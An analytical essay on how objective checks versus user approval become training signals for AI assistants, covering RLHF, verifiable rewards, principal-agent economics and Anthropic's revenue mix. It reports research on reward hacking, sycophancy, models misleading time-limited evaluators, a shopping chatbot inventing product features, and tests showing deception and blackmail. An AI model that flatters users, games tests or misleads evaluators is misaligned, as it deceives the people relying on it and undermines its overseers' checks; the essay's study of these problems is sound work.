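# AI assistants in markets with objective checks and markets with only user satisfaction

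## Objective checks, user satisfaction and how each becomes a training signal

Users of AI assistants vary a good deal in how well they can tell whether the work succeeded. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to change some code, then runs the build (the step that turns source code into a working program). If the build fails, a confident explanation from the assistant doesn't change that result. Now suppose someone describes a plan for a café, asks a chatbot whether it is good, and gets a fluent, encouraging reply. Whether the reply was right depends on customers, rent and luck over the next couple of years, so for now the person can report only whether they liked it.

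The failed build is an outcome check, which shows whether the work succeeded, regardless of whether the user likes the answer. The café owner's reaction is an approval signal, which is evidence of what users like or return to, such as ratings, choices between two answers, return visits and time spent. AI companies earn money from both kinds of customer, and both kinds of evidence can change the models. Which kind of evidence has more influence depends partly on revenue and partly on how training works.

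### From a score to a trained model

In each round of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want, because nobody can measure good judgment directly. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that defeats the purpose of the reward, a problem researchers call reward hacking. The standard example is a coding model that passes its tests by memorizing the expected outputs.

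In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, often by showing a person two answers and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers that get high scores from the reward model. The most common reward model gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. The formula does not measure accuracy, so if raters prefer agreeable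 answers, those answers score higher, and training can produce sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes the reward model's score, which approximates approval, which approximates correctness. Either approximation can introduce errors.

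With verifiable rewards, a program does the scoring instead of people, using a unit test (which runs code and compares the result with a known answer) or an answer key. In Lambert's example, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the program checks that it gives 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. The reward is 1 if all three are correct and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry soon followed. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the engineering reasons: the score is the same every time, is available immediately and costs almost nothing, whereas a learned reward model has flaws that training can exploit.

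Verifiable rewards work only when someone can write a program to check the answers. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats verifiable rewards and human feedback as complements. Verifiable rewards are less noisy, but they usually capture a narrow notion of quality, and correct answers to hard problems may be so rare that the model has little to learn from. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a compromise in which an AI judge marks each answer against a written list of criteria. This extends scoring to open-ended work, but the scores depend heavily on the judge.

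Outcome checks and verifiable rewards overlap but are not the same. Achance crash gives a service's owner a very good outcome check, but a training run cannot repeat it ten thousand times. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Willison (2025) quotes, says training needs a task that one can reset, attempt many times efficiently, and score. Much of what customers learn about an assistant's work fails at least one of those conditions.

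### Five properties of a check

Checks of either kind vary in quality, mostly because of five properties: whether a persuasive answer can change the result, how late the result arrives, what share of failures the check covers, whether anyone can trace a failure to the AI, and how much the check costs.

Approval diverges most from outcomes when an answer is persuasive. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, in which participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers from a non-sycophantic model. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. In one version of the experiment, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after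 training, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after.

That result is less reliable than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Fluri, Chandna and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained the answer. Without the answer, the model could learn little except how to sound right. When they repaired one version and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not rerun the human evaluations, and they accept that training on users' approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF with hired raters remains unclear.

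An objective check can come too late to be used in training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated customers who asked a chatbot for shopping advice and rated it before finding out whether the product met their needs. Over training, satisfaction rose while the customers' real benefit fell below zero, on a scale where a negative score means that bad purchases outweighed good ones. The trained model told one customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customers rated the advice after seeing how the purchase turned out, benefit and satisfaction rose together. The models were small and another AI model played the customers in training, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for how common the problem is.

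Persuasive presentation can't sway a program-computed check, but the check's main weakness is coverage, because it misses errors that its tests don't exercise. In the programming half of the study by Wen and colleagues, the reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. This was designed to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Over training, evaluators' approval rose by about 14 points while correctness barely changed. Truncation also affected this half of the study, cutting off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

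Tracing a failure to the AI is hard, as in the café owner's case. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes a trial of AI business advice that ran from May to November 2023 with 640 small business owners in Kenya, half of whom were randomly assigned an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Even with this design, the resulting paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, could not establish any average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who were doing badly lost about 8%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. A single owner whose profits fell could not have worked out how much of the fall was due to the chatbot.

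How often people check an answer depends on how much time and effort checking takes. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that a sudoku solution takes far less effort to check than to produce, while a novel diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance. Wei's list of what makes a task easy to train on includes agreement about what counts as good, speed, the ability to check many answers at once, low noise, and a graded score. The list reasonably omits traceability, since the model's answer is the only thing that varies in a training exercise, whereas almost everything varies in a customer's business.

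The table applies the five properties to seven kinds of work. The entries are judgments about how each check operates, not measurements.

| Check | Who pays | Can persuasion sway it? | How late? | Share of failures covered | Traceable to the AI? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests on code | Businesses and hobbyists | No, though a model may game the tests | Seconds | Only what the tests run | Yes | Near zero once the tests exist |
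| Production incidents (a live service breaks) | Mostly businesses | No | Hours to months | Visible breakage; quiet errors escape | Often disputed | High, since the damage comes first |
| Customer-service resolutions | Businesses; their customers judge | Yes | About a day | Misses customers who give up | Mostly | Near zero |
| Sales | Businesses | Yes: persuasion is the job | Minutes to months | Misses overselling until refunds arrive | Partly; price and product matter too | Low |
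| Legal memo, tested in a dispute | Businesses and individuals | A client, easily; a court, less so | Months or years, often never | Small | Weakly | A second lawyer's time, or a lawsuit |
| Health advice, tested by the patient's health | Mostly individuals | The patient, yes; a blood test, no | Days to years | Small; many ailments pass unaided | Weakly | From nothing to very high |
| Companionship, judged by mood and return visits | Individuals | Yes | Immediate | Only harms the user notices | Partly | Near zero |

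The table does not support a split between business customers with outcome checks and consumers with only approval. A teenager writing a game at home can check the code with unit tests, just as a bank can. A company that buys a legal memo may know little more about its quality than a patient knows about a diagnosis. Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer often cannot evaluate them even after using them. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) treats medical, legal and financial advice from AI as credence goods.

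Erlei's experiments also suggest that checking what an expert did helps little when customers cannot tell what they needed. Experts diagnosed a customer's problem and chose between a cheap treatment, which fixes only small problems, and an expensive one that always works. Among human players, the market became more efficient when experts were liable for solving the problem, but not when customers could see which treatment they had received. When AI models played both roles without liability, no customer and expert completed a successful deal. These were one-off encounters, so the experts had no reputation to lose, whereas real firms do.

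Customer service falls between the two kinds of market. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 per "outcome" for its support agent, Fin. Outcomes include conversations in which the customer confirms that the answer helped and those in which the customer leaves without asking for more help. The second kind counts as an "assumed resolution" after 24 hours of silence. Intercom therefore charges for a customer who gives up in frustration, unless the software detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. It removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. The check accepts either confirmation or silence, and a wrong answer can easily lead to silence.

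Sales figures are firmer, but they can measure the company's success rather than the customer's. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* includes saved cancellations and upsells among the results that its business customers pay for. A saved cancellation is good for the company, but the subscriber who wanted to cancel may disagree. Some billable outcomes also occur before any sale. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin qualifies a prospect and $0.99 when it rules one out, regardless of what the prospect later buys.

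### How strong a check has to be

An imperfect outcome check can still change what training rewards. In an example with invented numbers, a user holds a mistaken belief, and the model earns one point each time users approve of its answer. They approve of a correct but unwelcome answer 60% of the time and a wrong but agreeable one 80% of the time. If approval is the only signal, the wrong answer earns an average of 0.8 points and the correct one 0.6, so training favors the wrong answer.

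If an outcome check catches the wrong answer with probability *d* and deducts one point when it does, the wrong answer scores 0.8 − *d* on average, and training favors the correct answer only when *d* exceeds 0.2. If the deduction is half a point, the wrong answer scores 0.8 − 0.5*d*, and *d* must exceed 0.4. In general, the probability of detection times the deduction must exceed the gap in approval, which is 0.2 here. A deduction of 0.2 or less would not be enough even if the check caught every error.

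The five properties mostly act through *d*. If tests cover half of all failures and the company traces half of those to the model in time to use them, *d* is 0.25 and the correct answer averages slightly higher than the wrong one. If the company traces only a third, *d* falls to about 0.17 and the wrong answer averages higher. A check that also raises false alarms, penalizing one correct answer in ten, lowers the correct answer's average to 0.5 and raises the required *d* to 0.3.

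Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When training pressure is light, agreement with users' false beliefs increases if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Their model also gives the size of the shift. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β measures training pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the model in the invented example starts out giving the agreeable answer half the time, the gap of 0.2 raises that share to about 55% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 10. An outcome check with *d* = 0.5 and a one-point deduction reverses the gap, and the agreeable answer's share falls to about 5% at β = 10.

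Unlike the model in the two-answer example, real models can produce many different agreeable answers. Under heavy training, a few that score extremely well can outweigh the average, so a check that looks sufficient on average may fail. But if a model almost never agrees with false beliefs before training, there is very little sycophancy for training to amplify. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty on agreement. A developer who can recognize which beliefs are false can therefore fix some of the problem without any outcome check from customers.

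### Three routes from market to model

This arithmetic applies only once a customer's experience reaches the company that trains the model. It can get there by three routes, which carry quite different amounts of information.

The most direct way to turn user satisfaction into a training signal is for the company to use its customers' data as reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. About one message in a thousand gets one. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get different versions of a product. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Pushed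 too far, the training led to reward hacking, with replies that ended in lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

OpenAI also trained its April 2025 GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings, and later withdrew the update over sycophancy. Training data from live use can also include outcome checks, and some makers of coding tools train on live coding sessions. Hired raters work from written guidelines and can take time to check an answer, whereas users who tap a heart follow no guidelines.

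Customers' demands can shape what a company trains for even if none of their data enters the training. A bank choosing a coding assistant might try several on its own software and buy the one whose changes pass its tests. A lab that wants the contract then has reason to build thousands of practice tasks with tests attached. The lab learns what kind of success customers will pay for, but it writes the tests itself and never sees the bank's private code. Consumer demand can work the same way, for instance when a company rewrites its raters' guidelines because people seem to want a warmer tone. Demand can affect training a great deal or very little, depending on whether the developer can build a check that resembles the customer's.

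Finally, customers can leave for a rival. If revenue is usage-based, meaning that it depends on how much customers use the model, the company loses income as soon as a customer sends work elsewhere. With a fixed subscription, a customer who has stopped using the product may keep paying for months. Annualized revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, reflects such changes quickly, but it measures the current pace of revenue rather than a year's booked sales. Losing customers gives the company a strong incentive to improve, but it doesn't identify the answer that drove a customer away, and it depends on the customer having noticed a failure.

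Companies try to identify which replies keep users coming back, and Meta ended up using approval as the signal. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Ten percentage points more hearts went with 8% higher odds of being active. They cautioned that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies, and they trained on hearts. Even a company that mainly wants to keep its customers may therefore end up rewarding what they like in the moment, because it can link that signal to a particular answer.

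## Four views of what the market rewards

AI companies have begun to argue in public about whose customers make for better models. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and says business customers keep its incentives healthy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says much the same about ordinary users. Each company is defending the way it earns its money. Two other views are not part of either company's sales pitch. One is that user approval will keep shaping assistants whatever the companies intend. The other is that the checks businesses run, like user ratings, are proxies for what customers want. Few proponents of these four views have set out their case step by step, so the numbered steps here are a reconstruction that uses their own words where possible.

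### Businesses pay for results

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the commercial part of this argument in several interviews. The part about training comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay by the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton.

1. Businesses buy AI to get something done, and they can see whether it got done. Anthropic sells things to businesses, as Amodei puts it, "and those things directly have value."
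2. They will pay a lot more for a better model, while most consumers would hardly notice the improvement.
3. If a rival's model does the job better, they can take their spending there.
4. A model that learns from the consequences of its actions can become better than human raters know how to judge.
5. So a company that lives on business customers has strong reasons to build models that really work, and little to gain from flattery.

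Amodei supports the second step with a thought experiment. In a July 2025 podcast interview, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he imagined improving a model from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry. He guessed that perhaps 1% of consumers would care, but that the drug company Pfizer might pay ten times as much. He concluded that focusing on business "gives us better incentives to make the models better." He made a different argument at Davos in January 2026, in an interview that Chiang transcribed in *Read With Me*. He said that consumer AI pushes companies to maximize engagement, and that since "it's very hard to fight your own business incentives," it is easier to choose a business whose incentives you have less need to fight.

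A model could be excellent at biochemistry and still tell Pfizer's scientists that their favorite compound looks promising even when it doesn't. The Pfizer example therefore gives a reason to expect more capable models, but we would need a further argument to expect candid ones.

Silver and Sutton offer a possible version of that further argument. They write that most rewards for language models rest on "human prejudgement", meaning that an expert decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. The model then can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens afterwards, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured strength for a new material. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs. It generated a hundred million more by interacting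 with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Their essay fits the commercial argument less neatly than it first appears to, because it is not about business customers and its list of grounded signals includes likes and visits as well as profit and sales. They would also reward a cooking assistant based on the diner's report of whether the cake was tasty, which is an approval signal. That report is better than an expert's opinion of the recipe because the diner has eaten the cake, just as the simulated shoppers in the previous section gave more useful ratings once they knew what they had bought. When the rating is given therefore matters here at least as much as who is paying.

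If the argument is right, models should improve fastest where results can be checked objectively. Amodei said in July 2025 that progress on mathematics and code had been faster than progress on more subjective tasks, though he considered the gap temporary. It would also follow that models built for businesses should flatter less than models built for consumers, and that a supplier whose model keeps failing should lose customers quickly.

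The most serious difficulty is that a measurable result can be the wrong target. An agent rewarded for sales may learn to oversell. Silver and Sutton reply that the reward can itself adapt. In their sketch, a user asks for help getting fit, a neural network turns that goal into a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's reported satisfaction then adjusts the mixture. Developers can often correct a bad reward this way by trial and error, although the essay offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment." The reply is reasonable for fitness, because an exhausted user will complain. It is weaker for sales, because the company giving the feedback may be delighted with an agent that oversells. The scheme also makes user satisfaction the final measure of success, so it inherits any flaws in that measure.

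Amodei's own remarks also cast doubt on the claim that businesses can leave. At a New York Times event in December 2025, he said that switching models is harder than it appears, even for companies whose software calls them directly through an API (a programming interface), according to Analytics India Magazine's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic ‘Doesn’t Do Code Reds’*. He was answering a question about how well Anthropic could defend its position. Difficulty switching helps Anthropic do that, but it also means customers will put up with more failures before leaving.

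At the same event he described Anthropic as having "a little bit of a privileged position," with less need to worry about the back-and-forth between rivals. The contrast was with OpenAI, which had just moved staff onto improving ChatGPT in a "code red" after Google's latest success, as Drew had reported in The Information. Taken at face value, this means that the consumer companies faced more competitive pressure. That is awkward for the view that the threat of losing customers disciplines a developer.

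A focus on business may reduce sycophancy, but it has not removed it from Anthropic's models. Amodei told his Davos interviewer that deception, blackmail and sycophancy turn up in tests of all the models, including Anthropic's.

### People come back to what helps them

The main text for the consumer side is OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a short statement from August 2025, a few months after the company withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being too agreeable.

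1. People open ChatGPT for a purpose. More than time spent or clicks, OpenAI cares "whether you leave the product having done what you came for."
2. People return to things that served their purpose, so daily, weekly and monthly return visits show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to."
3. Those it truly helps will want it to do more, and will "decide to subscribe for the long haul."
4. So a company that wants subscribers wants to be useful to them: "Our goals are aligned with yours."

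This view is stronger than critics of chatbots usually allow, because many consumer questions do come with a check. Someone who asks how to stop a tap dripping will find out within the hour whether the advice worked. Even the statement's softer examples can be tested to some extent. A person who rehearses a tough conversation with their boss then has the conversation, and a patient who gets help with lab results takes the questions to a doctor, who may correct the chatbot. A single visit doesn't prove much, but over a few hundred visits a user gets a fair idea of whether to trust the chatbot on questions like the one about the tap. People judge dictionaries and mechanics in roughly this way, and a mechanic can learn something from repeat business.

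Unlike plain engagement-seeking, this view also predicts that some improvements should make people use the product less. OpenAI accepts this ("Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked"). In the same statement, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said that when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the user think it through without giving an answer. Each of these probably reduces usage a little, which is mild evidence that OpenAI means it. A stronger test would be whether return visits track an independent measure of benefit, and whether a flattering model that gets high ratings in its first week loses users over the following months.

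A return visit counts the same in usage figures whatever brought the person back. OpenAI acknowledges in its statement that GPT-4o failed, in what it calls rare cases, to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot would be a very loyal user, and would count as a success in daily, weekly and monthly figures. Anthropic, a rival, makes the general point in *Claude is a space to think*, a 2026 post explaining why its assistant carries no advertising. Anthropic writes that the amount of time people spend and how often they return "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful," since the best conversation might be a short one that settles the matter.

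Anthropic made that remark about advertising, which would give a company one more reason to chase those numbers. Anthropic earns money from subscriptions as well as enterprise contracts, so it can't credibly dismiss the idea that subscribers reward usefulness, and it doesn't do so in the post. The two companies disagree more about return visits than about subscriptions. Subscriptions reflect only the judgment of people who pay, so return visits are most of the evidence a company has of what free users think.

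OpenAI answers that it no longer relies on the momentary signal. It says it "changed how we use feedback" and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness in the real world. It also describes working with more than 90 physicians across over 30 countries on scoring guides for long, sensitive conversations. That seems the right thing to do, but it concedes a good part of the argument. If a user's return showed that a conversation had helped, the company wouldn't need physicians to help assess it. The statement doesn't explain how the long-term measure works, so an outsider can't yet tell whether it tracks benefit or only retention over a longer period.

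### Approval is the signal within reach

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, drew a gloomier lesson from the GPT-4o episode in the weeks after it. His argument holds even if no one at OpenAI wanted a flattering model.

1. Ratings and return visits arrive in enormous numbers, within seconds or days. News of whether the advice did any good arrives late, if it arrives.
2. User ratings, as companies collect them now, favor agreeable answers.
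3. When those numbers look good and the company's own testers feel uneasy, the numbers tend to win.
4. After a failure, the company adds a test for that failure and leaves in place the incentive that produced it.
5. So approval will keep shaping assistants, including at companies that say they regret it.

The third step is what happened with GPT-4o, when expert testers had misgivings but OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it. Mowshowitz expects trouble well beyond sycophancy, because A/B tests and thumbs-up buttons are misleading wherever the typical user's experience differs from the average outcome. Suppose a company tries a warmer model on a hundred people. Ninety-five like it slightly more and give it a thumbs-up. The other five slide further into a delusion, notice that something is wrong, and give it a thumbs-down. The warmer model wins 95 to 5 because every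 vote counts the same, however serious the effect on the user. In practice, several of the five would probably have given it a thumbs-up too.

Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, added a distinction that explains why some people consider this worse than ordinary reward hacking. If the reward comes from mathematics problems, a model that cheats produces answers that look right but aren't, which is a nuisance, but the harm is limited to the mathematics. A model rewarded by users learns to exploit the judgment of the same people everyone is relying on to notice the cheating.

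If this view is right, sycophancy is likely to return in new forms after each fix, and the failures that survive testing are likely to be those that please most people slightly and hurt a few badly. Companies are also likely to move from harder signals to easier ones, as Meta did when it trained on hearts rather than retention.

But the GPT-4o story ended with OpenAI withdrawing the model amid terrible publicity, which can be read as a market correcting an error within days. OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when user metrics looked good, and by August it said that it had changed its use of feedback. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for its promises, but he noted that it had not promised to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward, and that a new test for sycophancy would not catch whatever problem came next. The August statement doesn't settle whether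 OpenAI stopped, because "changed how we use feedback" could mean dropping the thumbs-up data, giving it less weight, or something else.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that plentiful ratings must strongly influence the model. A company may collect a billion ratings and give them almost no weight in training, or use them only to choose between two finished models. The five steps don't establish how much weight ratings receive. As the arithmetic in the previous section showed, a large enough penalty for agreeing with false beliefs can entirely cancel the incentive to seek approval. Whether companies apply such a penalty is an empirical question that reasoning about incentives can only partly answer.

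### A business check is a proxy too

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, opens *What failure looks like* (2019) with a worry that applies to everyone's signals, including the respectable ones.

1. Trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly. One can experiment with ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. One can't experiment in the same way with helping Bob decide whether he should.
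2. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, which widens the gap between the two sorts of goal.
3. The things that businesses check are also measurements. Corporations, in Christiano's phrase, will deliver value to consumers "as measured by profit."
4. So pressure from business customers improves whatever they measure and neglects the rest, and under enough pressure the measure stops tracking what it stood for.

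This neglect can occur without AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave economists their standard account of it, beginning with the example of teachers. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may work harder, but they may also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of what the test covers. In the model, an agent (the person doing the work) divides effort between tasks, and the principal (the person paying) can measure only some of them. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. The bonus encourages effort but also shifts it toward the measured tasks, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

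An example with invented numbers shows how. A supplier of coding software can put *m* units of work into passing the customer's tests, which the customer measures, and *u* units into keeping the code easy to maintain, which the customer doesn't measure. The supplier's cost of effort is ½*m*² + ½*u*² + ½*mu* − 6*m* − 6*u*. The term ½*mu* means that doing more of one kind of work makes the other more tiring. The two negative terms represent pride in the job, which leads the supplier to do some of both even without a bonus. Given a bonus *p* for each unit of *m*, the supplier does best where *m* + ½*u* = 6 + *p* and *u* + ½*m* = 6. The problem is that, by the second equation, every two extra units of measured work reduce unmeasured work by one unit.

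Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 4 to the customer and a unit of unmeasured work is worth either 4 or 12. The last two columns give the value of the work to the customer before subtracting the payment.

| Bonus *p* | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Total value if unmeasured work is worth 4 | Total value if it is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 36 | 60 |
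| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 56 |

Test results improve as the bonus rises in both columns, but the customer is better off only in the first. When the supplier's cost of effort is included and measurement has no noise, the best bonus equals the value of a measured unit minus half the value of an unmeasured one. This is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. A negative bonus would mean charging the supplier for passing tests, which isn't sensible, so the customer in the second case should offer no bonus.

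Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme version for a contractor remodeling a home. Suppose effort moves freely between the tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, such as attention to detail. Under a fixed wage, the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it however the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the contractor to put all of that effort into speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

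The result reverses if the two kinds of work help each other. If the sign of the ½*mu* term is changed so that doing one makes the other easier, a bonus of 3 raises measured work from 12 to 16 and unmeasured work from 12 to 14. Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists about business customers is over whether the two kinds of work help or hinder each other. If training a model to pass tests also makes it better at writing clean code, pressure to pass tests is good for everyone, but not if the training teaches the model to write whatever passes. The theory doesn't settle which of these happens, and the answer may well differ between kinds of work.

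Holmstrom and Milgrom also partly defend business customers. Contracts for commercial buildings often include a bonus or penalty for timely completion, while contracts for home remodeling rarely do, although delays make homeowners miserable. They attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality, which lets them reward speed safely. A bank with a good software review team is like the commercial buyer, while a small firm that only checks whether the program runs is more like the homeowner. Other remedies in their model are to weaken the bonus or to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another. For example, a customer might pay by result for bug fixes and a flat fee for design advice.

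The harm described so far is neglect. Christiano expects worse, because a powerful search for high scores will eventually find harmful ways to get them. Pursuing profit then comes to mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft." Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a smaller precedent, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Christiano adds an agent that tries millions of such tactics and keeps the ones that work.

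If this is right, scores on business checks should keep rising while the unmeasured parts of the work stop improving or get worse, and the gap should widen as training gets heavier. People may notice such gaps and close them. For example, customers who discover that an assistant writes unmaintainable code start testing for maintainability. Christiano grants that this works "for a while," but he claims that improving the measures eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand that over to trial and error too, which also optimizes for some measure.

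Carl Shulman, another researcher of AI risk, argued in the discussion under Christiano's post that the halfway world is unstable. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks. If they had lost the power to undo such things, they would end up losing nearly all control. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected that they would have dealt with the most overt failures, with AI systems helping to catch them, and that the remaining failures would be ones no one could easily recognize. The two therefore differ mainly over whether the tools that catch obvious problems would also catch subtle ones.

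For present-day assistants, the concession matters more than the long-run story. "For a while" may cover the whole period when people are choosing between today's products, and in that period the quality of a business's checks depends on how hard it works to improve them.

### Where the views part

Nobody in this argument denies that customers influence models. They disagree about five matters, and evidence can bear on all of them.

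1. **Who pays?** Amodei's argument has force only for companies that depend on business revenue, and OpenAI's only to the extent that subscribers bring in the money. If a company's income comes mostly from one group while most of its users belong to the other, the two arguments pull on the same model in different directions.

2. **Whose signals reach training?** The customers who pay the most need not be the ones whose data enters training. Mowshowitz's case depends on free and easy signals getting into the reward. Silver and Sutton's depends on consequences getting there, and it takes real engineering to bring them in.

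3. **What does training on approval do?** OpenAI treats the GPT-4o update as a mistake in how it used feedback, which better measurement can fix. For Mowshowitz it was a sample of what such feedback does whenever a company rewards it. The size of the effect matters here as much as its direction.

4. **How much do business customers' checks catch?** The answer decides whether a paying business is more like the commercial builder or the homeowner. It depends on how many failures the checks cover, and also on whether training against them improves the unmeasured part of the work or starves it.

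5. **Does any of this discipline extend beyond what customers can see?** A business can punish a supplier for an outage. It can't punish a flaw that it never discovers, or one that harms somebody else, and an individual subscriber can do still less. Fast-food chains hint at how far self-interest might stretch. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no incentive pay. They explain that an owner can safely have strong incentives because a run-down restaurant is the owner's own loss. An AI company with a reputation to protect is in something like the owner's position, for as long as the damage eventually shows.

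## Which customers bring in the revenue

Outsiders had little solid evidence about who pays for AI assistants until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public. US law required this prospectus before the company could sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from executives' remarks to shareholders and from unnamed people who talk to reporters. Google and Meta include their assistants in much larger advertising businesses, so it is even harder to tell who pays for those.

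### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, about 14 times the figure for the same months of 2025. The notes to the accounts divide it by how customers pay. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, from the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, gives the split as $13.06 billion of usage-based revenue (80%) and $3.22 billion of subscriptions (20%). In 2025 the split was 83% to 17%.

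The accounts split revenue into usage-based and subscription revenue, which doesn't match the division between businesses and consumers. Subscriptions include the Pro and Max plans that individuals buy, and also the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy. Usage-based revenue includes payments from hobbyists who pay by the request. Individual subscribers therefore supply less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, perhaps much less, but the split doesn't give the share that comes from businesses. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts the business share at 80%, which is a different measurement from the split in the accounts.

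Judging by the size of customers' bills, businesses probably bring in at least three quarters of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Few individuals spend $100,000 a year on a chatbot, and many small firms spend less than that, so the other 26% probably includes some business revenue too. It came from roughly 40 million customers who paid about $230 each on average, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro at $20 a month. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers spent more than $10 million each, and Sacra attributes about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to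 the top five.

A company's spending per employee depends heavily on the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files, runs tests and fixes what fails. In the third quarter, people on the Claude Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code averaged less than $75 a month. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent up to $1,500, about 20 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the heaviest Claude Code users against the average of everyone else. Still, a few heavy users can make up most of a company's bill. For example, if a company had 100 users, five programmers at $1,500 a month would cost $7,500, slightly more than the other 95 combined at $75 each.

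Anthropic books the computing used by non-paying Claude users as a sales and marketing expense. That category, which also includes partner fees, advertising and staff, came to $3.81 billion in the first half. The article in 华尔街见闻 argues from this accounting treatment, and from the lack of any count of daily or monthly users, that Anthropic doesn't care about ordinary users.

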